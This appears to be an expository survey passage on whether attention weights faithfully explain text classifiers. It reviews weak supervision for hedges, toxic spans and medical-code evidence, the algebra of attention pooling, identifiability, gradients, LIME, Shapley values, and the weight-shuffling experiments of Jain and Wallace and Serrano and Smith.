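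The method's F1 fell furthest short of the tagger's on tweets, where Rei and Søgaard trained one classifier to detect negative sentiment and another to detect positive sentiment. The word-level F1 was 19.23 for negative phrases and 30.45 for positive ones, compared with 37.02 and 42.24 for the taggers. The annotators had marked positive and negative phrases regardless of the tweet's overall label, so a tweet labelled negative can contain positive phrases. This breaks the method's assumption that a sentence outside the target class contains no words of that class. Some of the marks also require world knowledge. In one tweet the annotators marked "have" and "SuperBowl" as positive, which a classifier can match only if it has learned that hosting the event is good for a city.

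### Good classifiers with bad word labels

Bujel and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, show that a better classifier can produce much worse word labels. They also retrained Rei and Søgaard's BiLSTM, so their figures for it differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| Source of the word scores | Hedges: sentence F1 | Hedges: word F1 | Hedges: MAP | Errors: sentence F1 | Errors: word F1 | Errors: MAP |
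|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 1.63 | 14.15 | – | 23.19 | 33.95 |
| BiLSTM, soft attention | 84.16 | 72.42 | 87.82 | 84.75 | 28.73 | 48.56 |
| RoBERTa, soft attention | 86.25 | 8.45 | 20.04 | 85.62 | 32.16 | 48.90 |
| RoBERTa, weighted soft attention | 87.20 | 67.28 | 91.18 | 85.62 | 33.31 | 53.91 |
| RoBERTa, best attention head | 86.66 | 25.64 | 79.82 | 84.51 | 24.34 | 48.04 |
| RoBERTa, LIME | 86.66 | 57.14 | 78.44 | 84.51 | 24.60 | 37.90 |

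With plain soft attention, RoBERTa recognised hedged sentences better than the BiLSTM, but its word scores were little better than random. Squaring the scores before normalising them, which gives the weighted form, raised word F1 from 8.45 to 67.28 and sentence F1 by less than one point. A developer who checked only sentence F1 would not have noticed that plain soft attention was useless for highlighting words. The failure is also hard to predict from the task, since plain soft attention worked reasonably well on learner errors, the harder of the two tasks. Bujel and colleagues suggest that hedges such as "either ... or", whose parts can be far apart, encourage the network to spread its attention.

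The weighted form ranks hedges better than the BiLSTM (91.18 against 87.82) but has a lower F1, because the fixed threshold of 0.5 doesn't separate the hedges from the other words well. The main loss depends only on the ratios between scores, so this is probably because only the two extra losses, which have small weights, tie the scores to a threshold.

On learner errors, the weighted form has an F1 of 33.31, ten points above random scores and close to the 34.76 of Rei and Søgaard's tagger. That tagger is a BiLSTM, however, and a transformer trained on word labels would be a fairer comparison. Bujel and colleagues also tested a third collection, of essays by native speakers and by learners at several levels. The weighted form again did best, with an F1 of 24.35, against 18.53 for the BiLSTM and 16.73 for random scores.

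The methods in the last two rows of the table used human word labels. Bujel and colleagues computed the MAP of every attention head (one of the many attention mechanisms inside a transformer) on the development data, kept the best one, and then used word labels again to set its threshold. LIME also needed word labels for its threshold, as well as 5,000 masked copies of each sentence. Even so, neither method did better on learner errors than marking every word would have, and LIME's F1 on the third collection was 2.09, far below random.

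LIME agreed with human explanations better than attention did on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but it took about 1,000 times as long. Bujel and colleagues cite this result from 2019 experiments by Thorne and colleagues.

### Toxic comments and the problem of phrases

A program that points to the offensive part of a long comment can save moderators of online discussions time, but labels for offensive words are much rarer than labels for whole comments. In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) asked three crowd workers per post to highlight the toxic words in about 11,000 posts, and kept the characters that at least two had highlighted. They then trained classifiers on labels for whole posts and found toxic spans by applying a threshold, tuned on development data, to the attention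 weights.

A BiLSTM classifier reached an F1 of 57.7 this way, and the same type of network scored 58.9 when trained on the spans. The best tagger, a transformer pretrained to predict spans of text, reached 63.0. Posts without marked spans take less work to label, and when Pavlopoulos and colleagues added 80,000 of them to the BiLSTM classifier's training data, its F1 rose to 58.8, nearly matching the BiLSTM trained on spans.

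These scores are less impressive than they look because a system gets full marks for highlighting nothing in a post without marked spans. The annotators agreed on no toxic span in about 5,000 of the posts, so a system that never highlighted anything would score about 45. The BiLSTM with attention still scores nearly the same as its trained counterpart, but both are only 13 or 14 points above that baseline.

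Attention from BERT, another pretrained transformer, scored 49.1, barely above that level. Yet BERT was clearly better at classifying whole posts. Given one toxic and one non-toxic post, it scored the toxic one higher 96.1% of the time, against 90.9% for the BiLSTM. The two sets of attention weights are not equivalent, because the BiLSTM used its weights to build the vector that it classified. For BERT, Pavlopoulos and colleagues averaged all the heads in the last layer, and nothing in training encouraged that average to single out toxic words.

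*UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), an entry in a competition on toxic spans, used attention weights from a hate-speech classifier. The system found 78% of the single-word spans but only 16% of the longer ones in full, because most of the weight went to one word in the phrase. This fits the mathematics of training on sentence labels, where a word stops gaining weight once a stronger one has pushed the average above it. One highlighted word may be enough for a moderator to find the insult, but a program that deletes or rewrites the insult needs the whole phrase.

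Recent work still uses sentence labels in this way where span labels are scarce. *MUTEX* (2026) covers toxic spans in Urdu. In its weakly supervised system, one part of the network selects words, with a penalty for selecting many, and another predicts toxicity from the selected words alone. The system reached an F1 of 53.8, which *MUTEX* reports as 6.2% below full supervision. *ToxiTrace* (2026) starts with the word scores of a Chinese toxicity classifier. An algorithm joins high-scoring tokens into spans, and a large language model uses these spans and the text to mark the final ones. Errors in the scores matter less here because the language model can correct them.

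### Evidence for medical codes

Hospitals assign standardised codes to each patient's diagnoses and procedures, mainly for billing and statistics. There are more than 140,000 possible codes, and a coder may have to read thousands of words to choose among them. Software can suggest codes, but the coder must still find the passage that justifies each one. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), Mullenbach and colleagues used attention weights to pick out these passages. Hardly any records had word-level labels at the time, so the researchers asked experts to rate how informative the passages were.

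*MDACE* (2023) improved the situation by having professional coders mark the evidence in the records of 302 hospital admissions. Its examples again show the problem with phrases. For a heart bypass, the coders marked "left internal mammary artery to left anterior descending artery", while an attention model, trained only on codes, highlighted "mammary". For "Acute Renal Failure", the model highlighted "renal" and "creatinine", which doctors measure to assess kidney function.

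*MDACE* also trained a model whose attention weights had to match the marked evidence. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could do as well without training on these evidence labels. They trained each version of a RoBERTa-based model ten times. On 61 test records, attention weights had an average F1 of 36.6 when the model was trained without evidence labels and 42.2 when it was trained with them. Their approach, which does not train on evidence labels, reached 41.9. The standard deviations between training runs were 3 to 5 points, so 41.9 and 42.2 are indistinguishable.

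Their approach changes both the training and the score used to rank tokens. The model is trained to make the same predictions when about 90% of the text is masked. The new score, AttInGrad, multiplies each token's attention weight by a gradient-based score for that token, so a token ranks high only if neither value is low. Nearly all of the improvement came from the new score. With ordinary training, AttInGrad had an F1 of 41.5, while the special training raised the F1 of plain attention only from 36.6 to 37.0.

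The approach still needs some evidence labels, which Edin and colleagues used to choose the threshold. A hospital with a different code system would have to mark at least some evidence first.

They also looked into why plain attention varied so much between training runs. The attention weights were often high for tokens without letters or digits, such as punctuation marks. These made up 32.2% of all tokens in the test records but only 5.8% of those in the marked evidence. Agreement with human marks was lower in runs where more of the top five tokens were of this kind. Setting these tokens' scores to zero raised the F1 of attention from 36.5 to 40.2.

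Edin and colleagues hypothesise that the encoder stores information about the context at these uninformative positions, and the last attention layer then picks it up. Nothing in the loss penalises this, so the location can change with each training run. This is a real counterpart to the hypothetical classifier that marks hedged sentences at the full stop. If the hypothesis is right, a high weight on a comma may correctly show where the network got its information, although the coder learns nothing from it.

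Edin and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that training on the marked evidence mainly made the attention weights a better explanation and did little to change what the model relied on. If the model had learned to use better evidence, its gradient scores should have improved too, but the F1 of one gradient score was 31.6 without evidence labels and 32.0 with them, a difference well within the variation between runs. A developer who saw only the rise from 36.6 to 42.2 could easily have concluded that the model now reasoned more like a coder.

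*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at two of these trained models, one trained on evidence labels and one not. It counted how often the highlighting would lead a coder to the right place. The model trained on evidence labels found at least one correct token in about 80% of cases. Exact matches were much rarer, but this model had more of them than the other one.

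Their results are also useful for longer texts in general, since the records average about 2,000 words. A long text tends to repeat the same fact. The models often highlighted "hypertension" in several places where the human coders had marked it once, and the repeated mentions count as errors. Beckh and colleagues also checked every case in which the model's evidence and the coders' marks shared no token. Judging by the highlighted words alone, they found that the model's evidence still matched the coders' in meaning in 46% of these cases for one model and 53% for the other. These percentages are rough, because the judges were two of the researchers, who had only basic medical knowledge. But F1 evidently understates how useful the highlighting is in such records.

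Records with marked evidence are still scarce, and more of them would help. *From Documents to Spans* (2026), which trains large language models to assign codes and give evidence for them, notes that existing datasets typically lack such marks.

### Human marks as a standard

Comparison with human marks can show whether highlighting will help someone find errors, insults or diagnoses. Even for this purpose, the marks are an imperfect standard because people disagree about which words to mark. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had five annotators mark the same 87 posts and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.48 for all the posts and 0.65 for the 31 that all five considered toxic. Some toxic posts have no toxic words to mark. For example, the annotators marked nothing in a post that complains about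 people from Portland moving to California and "ruining the culture".

The instructions given to annotators also affect which words they mark. For *MDACE*, one team of professional coders marked enough evidence to justify each code, and another marked all the relevant evidence. Beckh and colleagues found that the first team's marks were a subset of the second's, as the instructions would suggest, for only 55 of the 331 codes that both teams had assigned to the same documents, though their count may leave out cases in which the marks were identical. A model could therefore agree well with one team and poorly with the other.

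Careless marking also distorts the comparison. In one record, the only words marked as evidence of a history of smoking were "in the distant past". A model that highlighted "Smoked" instead would have lost points, even though that word is better evidence.

The more serious limitation is that agreement with human marks doesn't measure faithfulness. A model may rely on a cue that people did not mark, and an explanation that correctly reports the cue then counts as wrong. Beckh and colleagues found that the models sometimes highlighted a drug along with the disease, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles". The drug is a good predictor, and the model may well have used it, but a coder would object that a prescription doesn't establish a diagnosis, especially if doctors also use the drug for other conditions. Human marks cannot distinguish a model that relied on the drug from one that merely gave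 it a high score.

The marks are also missing for wrong predictions, where a developer would need them most. If a model assigns a wrong code, the record contains no correct evidence for that code, so the comparison leaves these cases out. Edin and colleagues point out that an explanation of a wrong prediction can look plausible only if it does not reflect the model's reasoning. They therefore warn against choosing explanation methods for plausibility alone.

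Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, measured both plausibility and faithfulness. They asked four open language models, released in 2023 and 2024, to classify film-review sentences and then list the words that supported the answer. They compared these self-explanations with the words people had marked and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the input tokens.

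For English reviews, the self-explanations of three models agreed with the human marks at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60, and those of the fourth at 0.32 to 0.35. LRP's agreement with people was slight at best. Brandl and Eberle note that most of the self-explanations matched the human marks better than different groups of people had matched each other in an earlier study. But the comparison favours the models. In one of the two sets of reviews, the human marks were a majority vote over about eight people, which is easier to match than one person's marks. The researchers also told the models how many words to choose, because without a limit the models had listed about 80% of the words, while people marked about 30%.

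Agreement was lower when models checked news articles for signs of forced labour. Among these signs, it was highest for physical and sexual violence (kappa 0.24 to 0.44) and lowest for abuse of vulnerability (0.06 to 0.16). Brandl and Eberle suggest this is because violence has clearer keywords. As with hedges, agreement with people partly reflects how much the task depends on a few keywords.

They then masked the words each method had selected and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer fell. On this rough test of faithfulness, the self-explanations, the LRP scores and the human marks did about equally well, although LRP had barely agreed with people. LRP's result was modest partly because its highest scores often fell on the instructions in the prompt, which were not masked. In this experiment, how well a method agreed with people did not indicate how much the model depended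 on the words the method selected.

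## What the mathematics says an attention weight measures

With a linear output layer, z is the attention-weighted sum of the tokens' support values s_i = w · h_i. Each token therefore contributes α_i s_i, and its attention weight α_i is only one of the two factors. The weight is never negative, so it can't show whether the token counted for or against the label. It also can't show how much the token counted, because a token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its support value is near zero.

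An invented text of three tokens shows how far the weight and the contribution can differ.

| Token | Weight α | Support s | Contribution αs | z without the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.73 |

The contributions add up to 0.56. A heatmap would colour A the darkest, although A contributes only 0.06 and B contributes 0.60.

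The last column assumes that deleting a token leaves the other hidden states and scores unchanged, and that the remaining weights grow in proportion until they sum to 1 again. Deleting A more than doubles z, even though A's own contribution is positive. A takes up 0.6 of the weight, and most of that goes to B once A is gone. In general, deleting token i lowers z by

α_i (s_i − z) / (1 − α_i)

The difference s_i − z also determines whether a token gains weight during training. A token's weight therefore affects the output both by scaling that token's own support and by reducing the share left for the other tokens.

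### Many weightings, one output

Suppose someone knows the three support values and the output of 0.56, but not the weights. The weights have to satisfy two equations, one for their sum and one for the output:

α_A + α_B + α_C = 1

0.1 α_A + 2 α_B − α_C = 0.56

Two equations don't determine three unknowns. The weights still satisfy both equations if we add any multiple of (3, −1.1, −1.9) to them, though no weight can be negative. The possible weights therefore run from (0, 0.52, 0.48) to (0.76, 0.24, 0), so token A could have anywhere from none of the weight to about three quarters of it.

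With T tokens there are usually T − 2 such free directions, so a 200-word review has 198. If all the support values are equal, the second equation adds no restriction on the weights, and every distribution gives the same output.

This freedom has limits. B's weight never falls below 0.24, because A and C support the label too weakly to reach 0.56 without B. The closer z is to the highest support in the text, the more weight must lie on tokens with high support. Weights are therefore least informative when most tokens support the label about equally, and more informative when a few tokens support it strongly.

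Some trained classifiers come close to the uninformative case. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, passed each hidden state of a BiLSTM classifier through the output layer separately, as if it had all the attention. In one film-review sentence, most tokens gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence did. On average, a single hidden state gave the predicted label a probability of 0.89 for news topics, 0.71 for film-review sentences and 0.57 for two kinds of anaemia in hospital records (0.5 would be neutral). So the news classifier would give much the same answers with many other weights, while the choice of weights could matter more for the hospital records.

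The alternative weights satisfy the equations, but the network computes its weights from the hidden states with a fixed formula that may never produce them. Researchers have since disputed how much this matters in experiments that replace or retrain the weights. The contributions are not unique either, since with the weights (0, 0.52, 0.48) they become 0, 1.04 and −0.48. Non-uniqueness rules out only the inference that the classifier needed these particular weights to reach its output.

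### Weights inside a transformer

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a stronger result for attention heads, which take a weighted average of transformed token vectors. They call a head's weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They studied when different weights give exactly the same output vector, because everything computed from that vector is then also the same, however nonlinear the later layers are.

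In the standard version of BERT, the transformed vectors span at most 64 dimensions. Keeping their weighted average fixed imposes at most 64 equations on the weights, and requiring the weights to sum to 1 adds another. For a text of 128 tokens, the weights can therefore change in at least 63 independent directions without changing the average. Softmax weights are all positive, so they can always change by some amount before one turns negative, though very little if a single token has nearly all the weight.

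The same reasoning applies to attention pooling. If hidden states have 300 entries, other weights can reproduce the whole pooled vector only if some hidden states are redundant, which is guaranteed only when the text has more than 301 tokens. Three tokens are usually enough for other weights to reproduce z alone.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition of non-identifiability, which counts alternative weights only if the first stage of the head's computation can produce them.

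Brunner and colleagues also proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. Suppose two tokens have identical transformed vectors and weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Only the sum of the two weights affects the output, so effective attention gives each token 0.3. In BERT, effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer. On Wikipedia passages, ordinary weights peaked in the middle layers at the separator token, which marks the end of each passage in BERT's input. Effective attention had no such peak, so the peak did not affect what those layers computed.

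Effective weights can be negative, and they need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant called efficient attention, which is also identifiable but remains a probability distribution. Brunner and colleagues, however, think that the signs may carry useful information. The example with tokens A, B and C supports them, but it also shows what the method loses. If z is the output to preserve, the effective weight of token i is

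z s_i / Σ_k s_k²

which gives 0.01 for A, 0.22 for B and −0.11 for C. The signs are now right, and B comes first. But the original weights enter this formula only through z, so every alternative set of weights from the previous section gives the same three numbers. Removing whatever the output doesn't determine has also removed the network's actual choice of weights. An attention head loses less information this way because its output has many dimensions instead of one.

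Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiplied each attention weight by the length (norm) of the token's transformed vector, which the weight alone leaves out. On 992 Wikipedia passages, BERT gave large weights to separator tokens, commas and full stops, but their vectors tended to be short, so they added little to the head's output. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separator tokens, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for ordinary tokens. BERT also reduced the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, while the weights hardly depended on word frequency.

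In a translation system, this correction also gave more accurate word alignments than the weights alone. For a pooling classifier, the product α_i s_i is the better measure. Even a long vector has no effect on z if it is orthogonal to the output layer's weights, and its length doesn't show whether it supports or opposes the label.

### What a hidden state contains

Kobayashi and colleagues' result offers one explanation for a large weight on a comma, which is that the vector there is short and adds little. Another is that the encoder mixes information from different words. In "Not good, but cheap", the hidden state at the comma may hold the negative judgement from "Not good". A large contribution from the comma is then correct for that position, although the evidence came from other words.

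This is the general form of the *Moonport* problem. The formula z = Σ α_i s_i divides the output exactly among positions, but it divides the output among words only if each hidden state represents its own word. Correcting the size or removing irrelevant weights doesn't help, because neither changes hidden states that mix information from several words.

Brunner and colleagues measured mixing in BERT on 408 examples from a collection of paraphrases. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each hidden state depends on each input token. After the first layer, the input token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total. By the last layer, its median share had dropped to 10.7%, and for 30% of the tokens, some other token had a larger share.

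Even so, Brunner and colleagues could identify the original token from its last-layer hidden state 93% of the time. They trained a linear map from hidden states back to input vectors and picked the closest input token in the same text. A hidden state can therefore be traced to its own word even when most of its content comes from other words, so a successful match doesn't justify attributing the whole hidden state to that word.

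Tutek and Šnajder call this mixing of information across positions "lateral information leakage" and believe it explains why so many hidden states in their BiLSTM each produced nearly the final prediction on their own. Training on sentence labels does not require the network to keep information about the word at each position.

If each hidden state depends only on its own word, this problem disappears. Each word then has two fixed numbers, its attention score and its support, and anyone with a table of these numbers could calculate the classifier's output by hand. The last column of the first table would also give the exact effect of deleting each word from the text. But such a classifier cannot give "good" a different support after "not", and its attention weights alone would still not show the sign or size of each word's contribution.

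The weights of such a classifier provably become useful in at least one case. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* analyses a classifier whose encoder does no mixing, trained only on labels for whole sequences. Only the positive sequences contain a signal, much as only hedged sentences contain hedges. The signal is weak and appears in a few randomly placed tokens, and everything else is noise. After two training steps, the vector that produces the attention scores points partly in the direction of the signal, so tokens with the signal get more weight. The output weights learn the same signal, so these tokens also tend to have more support.

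The analysis also shows why attention helps on this task. A plain average dilutes the signal as the sequence gets longer, so the signal has to grow with the square root of the length for the classifier to find it. With attention, logarithmic growth can be enough. However, the data are artificial and contain only random noise and one signal, without film titles or other shortcuts that compete with it.

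In a transformer, displaying the support values s_i instead of the attention weights can also mislead. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, studied image classifiers, whose tokens are small patches of a picture. Applying the output layer to each patch separately gives a class score per patch, the counterpart of s_i. In 19 of 25 classifiers, the patches showing the object scored higher on average than the background in at least two thirds of the images. In four others, the object patches scored higher in fewer than 15% of the images, although these classifiers were also accurate.

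Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a one-layer toy transformer can solve a simple task perfectly, with identical final output, whether its patch scores favour the object, favour the background or barely distinguish them. This is possible because the model classifies a separate token that collects information from the patches through a matrix. The matrix can reverse the sign of that information, with other weights compensating. In attention pooling, s_i enters z directly, so the proof doesn't carry over to the classifiers in the earlier sections. Schaffer and colleagues also note that the training loss doesn't affect the patch scores they read out from the toy model, and that the toy model can't be used to predict which of the three patterns a real network will learn.

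### What gradients and LIME add

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas that show how attention weights differ from two alternative scores. Their sentiment classifier is a one-layer transformer with several attention heads. Each head computes attention weights from a special classification token to every token and uses them to average the tokens' value vectors. A linear layer turns the heads' averages into a score, which is positive for a favourable review.

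For a model with a single head, let s_t be the result of applying the linear layer to the value vector of token t. The score is then z = Σ_t α_t s_t, as in attention pooling. Their first theorem gives the gradient of z with respect to the token's input vector. Rearranged, it is

gradient at t = α_t [u + (s_t − z) r]

Here u is the direction of change in the input vector that most increases the token's support, and r is proportional to the direction that most increases its attention score. Both are the same for every token in the text. The first term is the effect of changing what the token contributes, and the second is the effect of changing its attention weight.

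The attention weight multiplies both terms of the gradient, which helps explain why gradient scores correlate with attention in such models. Among tokens whose support is close to z, the second term nearly vanishes, and the length of the gradient ranks them in the same order as attention. Agreement between attention and gradient saliency is therefore weak evidence for either in a model this simple, because the formula for the gradient includes the attention weight.

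A common variant multiplies the gradient by the token's input vector. In this model that gives

α_t s_t + α_t (s_t − z) e_t

where e_t is the attention score before softmax. The first term is the token's contribution, with its sign.

Their second theorem concerns LIME, which in their version replaces words with a placeholder for an unknown word. For long texts and many altered copies, the coefficient of a word that occurs once is approximately

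(3/2) (α_t s_t − α′_t s′_t)

where α′_t and s′_t are the weight and support that belong to the placeholder at the same position. LIME thus compares the word's contribution with the placeholder's. It can give a word a coefficient near zero because the placeholder happens to contribute as much, so the choice of placeholder matters.

Both formulas can be negative, and both include the value vectors and the last layer, which are not part of the attention weights. In one of Lopardo and colleagues' examples, all the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input marked it as negative. The attention weights ranked "popular" above it.

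With several heads, a token's contribution is the average over heads of its weight times its support, so the average weight alone doesn't determine it. For example, a token might get most of its attention from a head in which its support is zero.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME can give more useful insights than attention weights. Their theorems show only that the weights leave out part of the computation, but in this model the product α_t s_t supplies the missing parts without gradients or altered texts. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that practical transformers have many layers, nonlinear steps and connections that bypass attention, and that approximation errors could build up from layer to layer.

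The LIME theorem also assumes that all the tokens in a text are different, although the formula closely matched LIME's output on a review of 99 tokens with 71 distinct words. It further assumes that the exponentials of the attention scores stay between two fixed bounds, which makes every weight small as texts get longer. The theorem is therefore of little use for a short sentence in which "may" has 0.8 of the weight.

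### Dividing the credit

In the first table, token A contributes 0.06 to z, yet deleting it raises z by 0.69. Both numbers are correct. A's contribution is how much z would fall if A's term were removed and the other tokens' weights stayed the same. Deleting A also redistributes its weight among the other tokens.

The Shapley value is a standard method in game theory for dividing the payoff of joint work among the players. Players are added one at a time, in every possible order, and a player's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that player joins. In a text, the players are the tokens, and the payoff could be the classifier's output.

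The Shapley value handles redundant evidence better than leave-one-out does. Suppose a sentence has two hedges, and either one is enough for the label "expresses uncertainty". Removing one doesn't change the label, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value gives each hedge half the credit, because the label changes when the first hedge is added, and each hedge comes first in half of the possible orders.

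Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention weights cannot be Shapley values unless all tokens receive equal attention. Shapley values add up to the total payoff, so they took the payoff to be the total attention. In a transformer, each token that attends to others gives out weights that sum to 1, so its presence adds 1 to the payoff, however much attention it receives. A token that only receives attention adds nothing, since the others would redistribute its share if it were absent. Neither value matches the attention the token receives.

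Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also proved a positive result for attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between tokens in successive layers and calculates the largest possible flow through the network. For tokens in the same layer, the flow through each token is its Shapley value when the payoff is the total flow. They caution that this payoff reflects the model's confidence, not whether its prediction is correct.

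The first proof redistributes a missing token's attention among the remaining tokens, while the second calculates the flow once for the whole text and leaves out the missing token's part. Any fixed set of numbers is the set of Shapley values for a game in which each group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers, so under the second convention attention weights would also be Shapley values. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which extends the method to other transformers, calls the theoretical correspondence trivial and adds that the 2021 construction may give unequal credit to tokens that should get the same. The result therefore gives little reason to trust flows over weights as an account of what determined the prediction.

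Shapley values depend on the choice of payoff and on what it means for a token to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that divide a prediction among its inputs and conclude that all of them depend on such assumptions. In the three-token text, the payoff can be z, with a value of zero for an empty text. If absent tokens leave their weight unused, the Shapley values are the contributions, 0.06 for A, 0.60 for B and −0.10 for C. If the other tokens take over the weight, the values are −0.25, 1.35 and −0.54. Both sets add up to 0.56 and give B the largest value, but A, the token with the most attention, counts for the label in the first set and against it in the second.

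## Experiments that change the attention weights

In theory, many different sets of attention weights can produce the same output. To find out how much a trained classifier depends on the weights it computed, researchers change them and measure how the output changes. Three teams published such experiments in 2019 and drew conflicting conclusions. They used recurrent or simpler networks, not the pretrained transformers that have since become standard.

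### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTM classifiers on film reviews, tweets, news and hospital records, among other texts. For each test text, they computed the hidden states once and kept them fixed. They then randomly shuffled the attention weights among the tokens 100 times and recorded how much each shuffle changed the prediction.

They measured how far the prediction moved using total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two predicted distributions. With only two labels, TVD is the size of the change in either label's probability, so a drop from 0.91 to 0.20 is a TVD of 0.71. Each text's result is the median TVD over its 100 shuffles.

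Shuffling the attention weights would greatly change the toy classifier's output for "Aspirin may reduce swelling". In half of all possible orders, the weight of 0.81 lands on "Aspirin" or "swelling", and the probability of uncertainty falls from 0.91 to about 0.20 or less.

In many real texts, however, shuffling the attention weights made little difference to the prediction, even where a few tokens had most of the attention. The classifier gave one hostile film review, which contains the phrase "what a waste of time", a 0.01 probability of being positive. The median shuffle changed the output by only 0.006, although a reader of the heatmap would attribute the prediction to the word "waste".

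The main exception was the task of predicting from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient has diabetes. For patients with diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are very reliable signs of the diagnosis, and that the probability drops sharply when those words lose their weight. Their explanation fits the algebra, in which the weights are most informative when a few tokens support the label much more strongly than the rest.

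In 2020, Tutek and Šnajder measured how many decisions change, which a median change in probability doesn't show. They trained similar BiLSTMs, then shuffled the attention weights or made them all equal and computed F1 again. The figures are percentages, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | F1, own weights | Change when shuffled | Change when made equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: world or business (AG News) | 95.9 | −3.9 | −2.3 |
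| Film-review sentences (SST) | 84.2 | −5.0 | −2.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 88.3 | −13.4 | −10.0 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 90.9 | −14.1 | −9.8 |
| Hospital records: type of anemia | 92.4 | −22.4 | −21.6 |

On the diabetes task, every change to the weights reduced F1 to 0. The news classifier performed nearly as well without its own weights, whereas the anemia classifier lost almost a quarter of its F1. Tutek and Šnajder's other measurement showed the same difference, since a single hidden state was usually enough for a confident prediction about news but not about anemia. So some classifiers of this kind do depend on their attention weights.

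The encoder's depth also seems to matter. In a preliminary experiment with three BiLSTM layers instead of one, shuffling the attention weights lowered the score by only 1.4 points on IMDb and not at all on 20 Newsgroups. More layers give the encoder more chances to spread the evidence over all positions, and once the evidence is spread, it makes little difference which positions get the weight.

### Searching for the most different weights

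For each text, Jain and Wallace then used an optimisation procedure to find weights as different as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01 in TVD. The limit was 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible outputs. They again kept the hidden states fixed.

The measure of difference was Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). With m_i as the average of the two weights at token i, it is

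JSD(α, α′) = ½ Σ_i α_i ln(α_i / m_i) + ½ Σ_i α′_i ln(α′_i / m_i)

JSD is 0 when two sets of attention weights are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no token has weight in both. If some tokens lose all their weight to tokens that had none, and the other tokens keep theirs, JSD is 0.69 times the share of the weight that moved. A JSD of 0.40 corresponds to moving about 58% of the weight in this way.

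For many texts the search came close to the maximum. In the review with "waste of time", it found weights that concentrated on the word "was" and still gave a probability of 0.01. Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for such alternatives to be rarer when the original weights singled out one token. Diabetes was again the exception. Records of patients with the disease allowed little change in the weights, while records of patients without it allowed a lot, perhaps because no particular word shows that a patient does not have diabetes.

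Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading. They also acknowledged that their argument is weaker if a text contains several pieces of evidence that would each be sufficient, or if the network's attention component would be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

In a sentence with two hedges, moving the weight from one to the other may leave the output unchanged, even though both heatmaps highlight real evidence. Finding one alternative set of weights that gives the same output therefore proves only that the original weights were not necessary. The random shuffles are better evidence that the weights had little effect, because in a long text they usually move the large weights to irrelevant words.

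### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a weaker criterion. They tested only whether the output depends on the hidden states with high attention weights, without considering the words of the text. To test a hidden state, they set its weight to zero, scaled up the other weights so that they summed to 1 again, and reran the output layer. Without the rescaling, the pooled vector would shrink to a size that the output layer was never trained on.

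With a linear output layer, a token with a large weight can still be dispensable in this test if its support is close to the average of the whole text, because the other tokens take over its weight.

Serrano and Smith used classifiers that sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, and reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp into five or ten ratings. They counted how often the predicted class changed, which they called a decision flip. The table gives the percentage of test texts in which removing a single hidden state flipped the decision of a recurrent classifier with attention over words. The figures are sums of the relevant cells in the tables in their appendix.

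| Hidden state removed | Yahoo Answers | IMDb | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Highest attention weight | 9.3 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Highest gradient | 7.7 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Highest product of the two | 13.8 | 18.5 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

The hidden state with the most attention is far more likely to matter than one chosen at random. Still, in at least 85% of the texts, removing the token with the most attention did not change the decision. One reason is that a text often contains several signs of its topic or rating. But the stability of the IMDb classifier's decisions may still seem surprising, because it chose among ten ratings and was right only about half the time, and even a change from 8 to 9 stars counted as a different decision.

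Text length doesn't fully explain the result either. Serrano and Smith also tested networks that pool sentences in the last step, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the highest weight flipped 9.2% to 14.4% of decisions. Removing it often changed the output distribution hardly more than removing a random sentence did, even when its weight was 0.4 higher.

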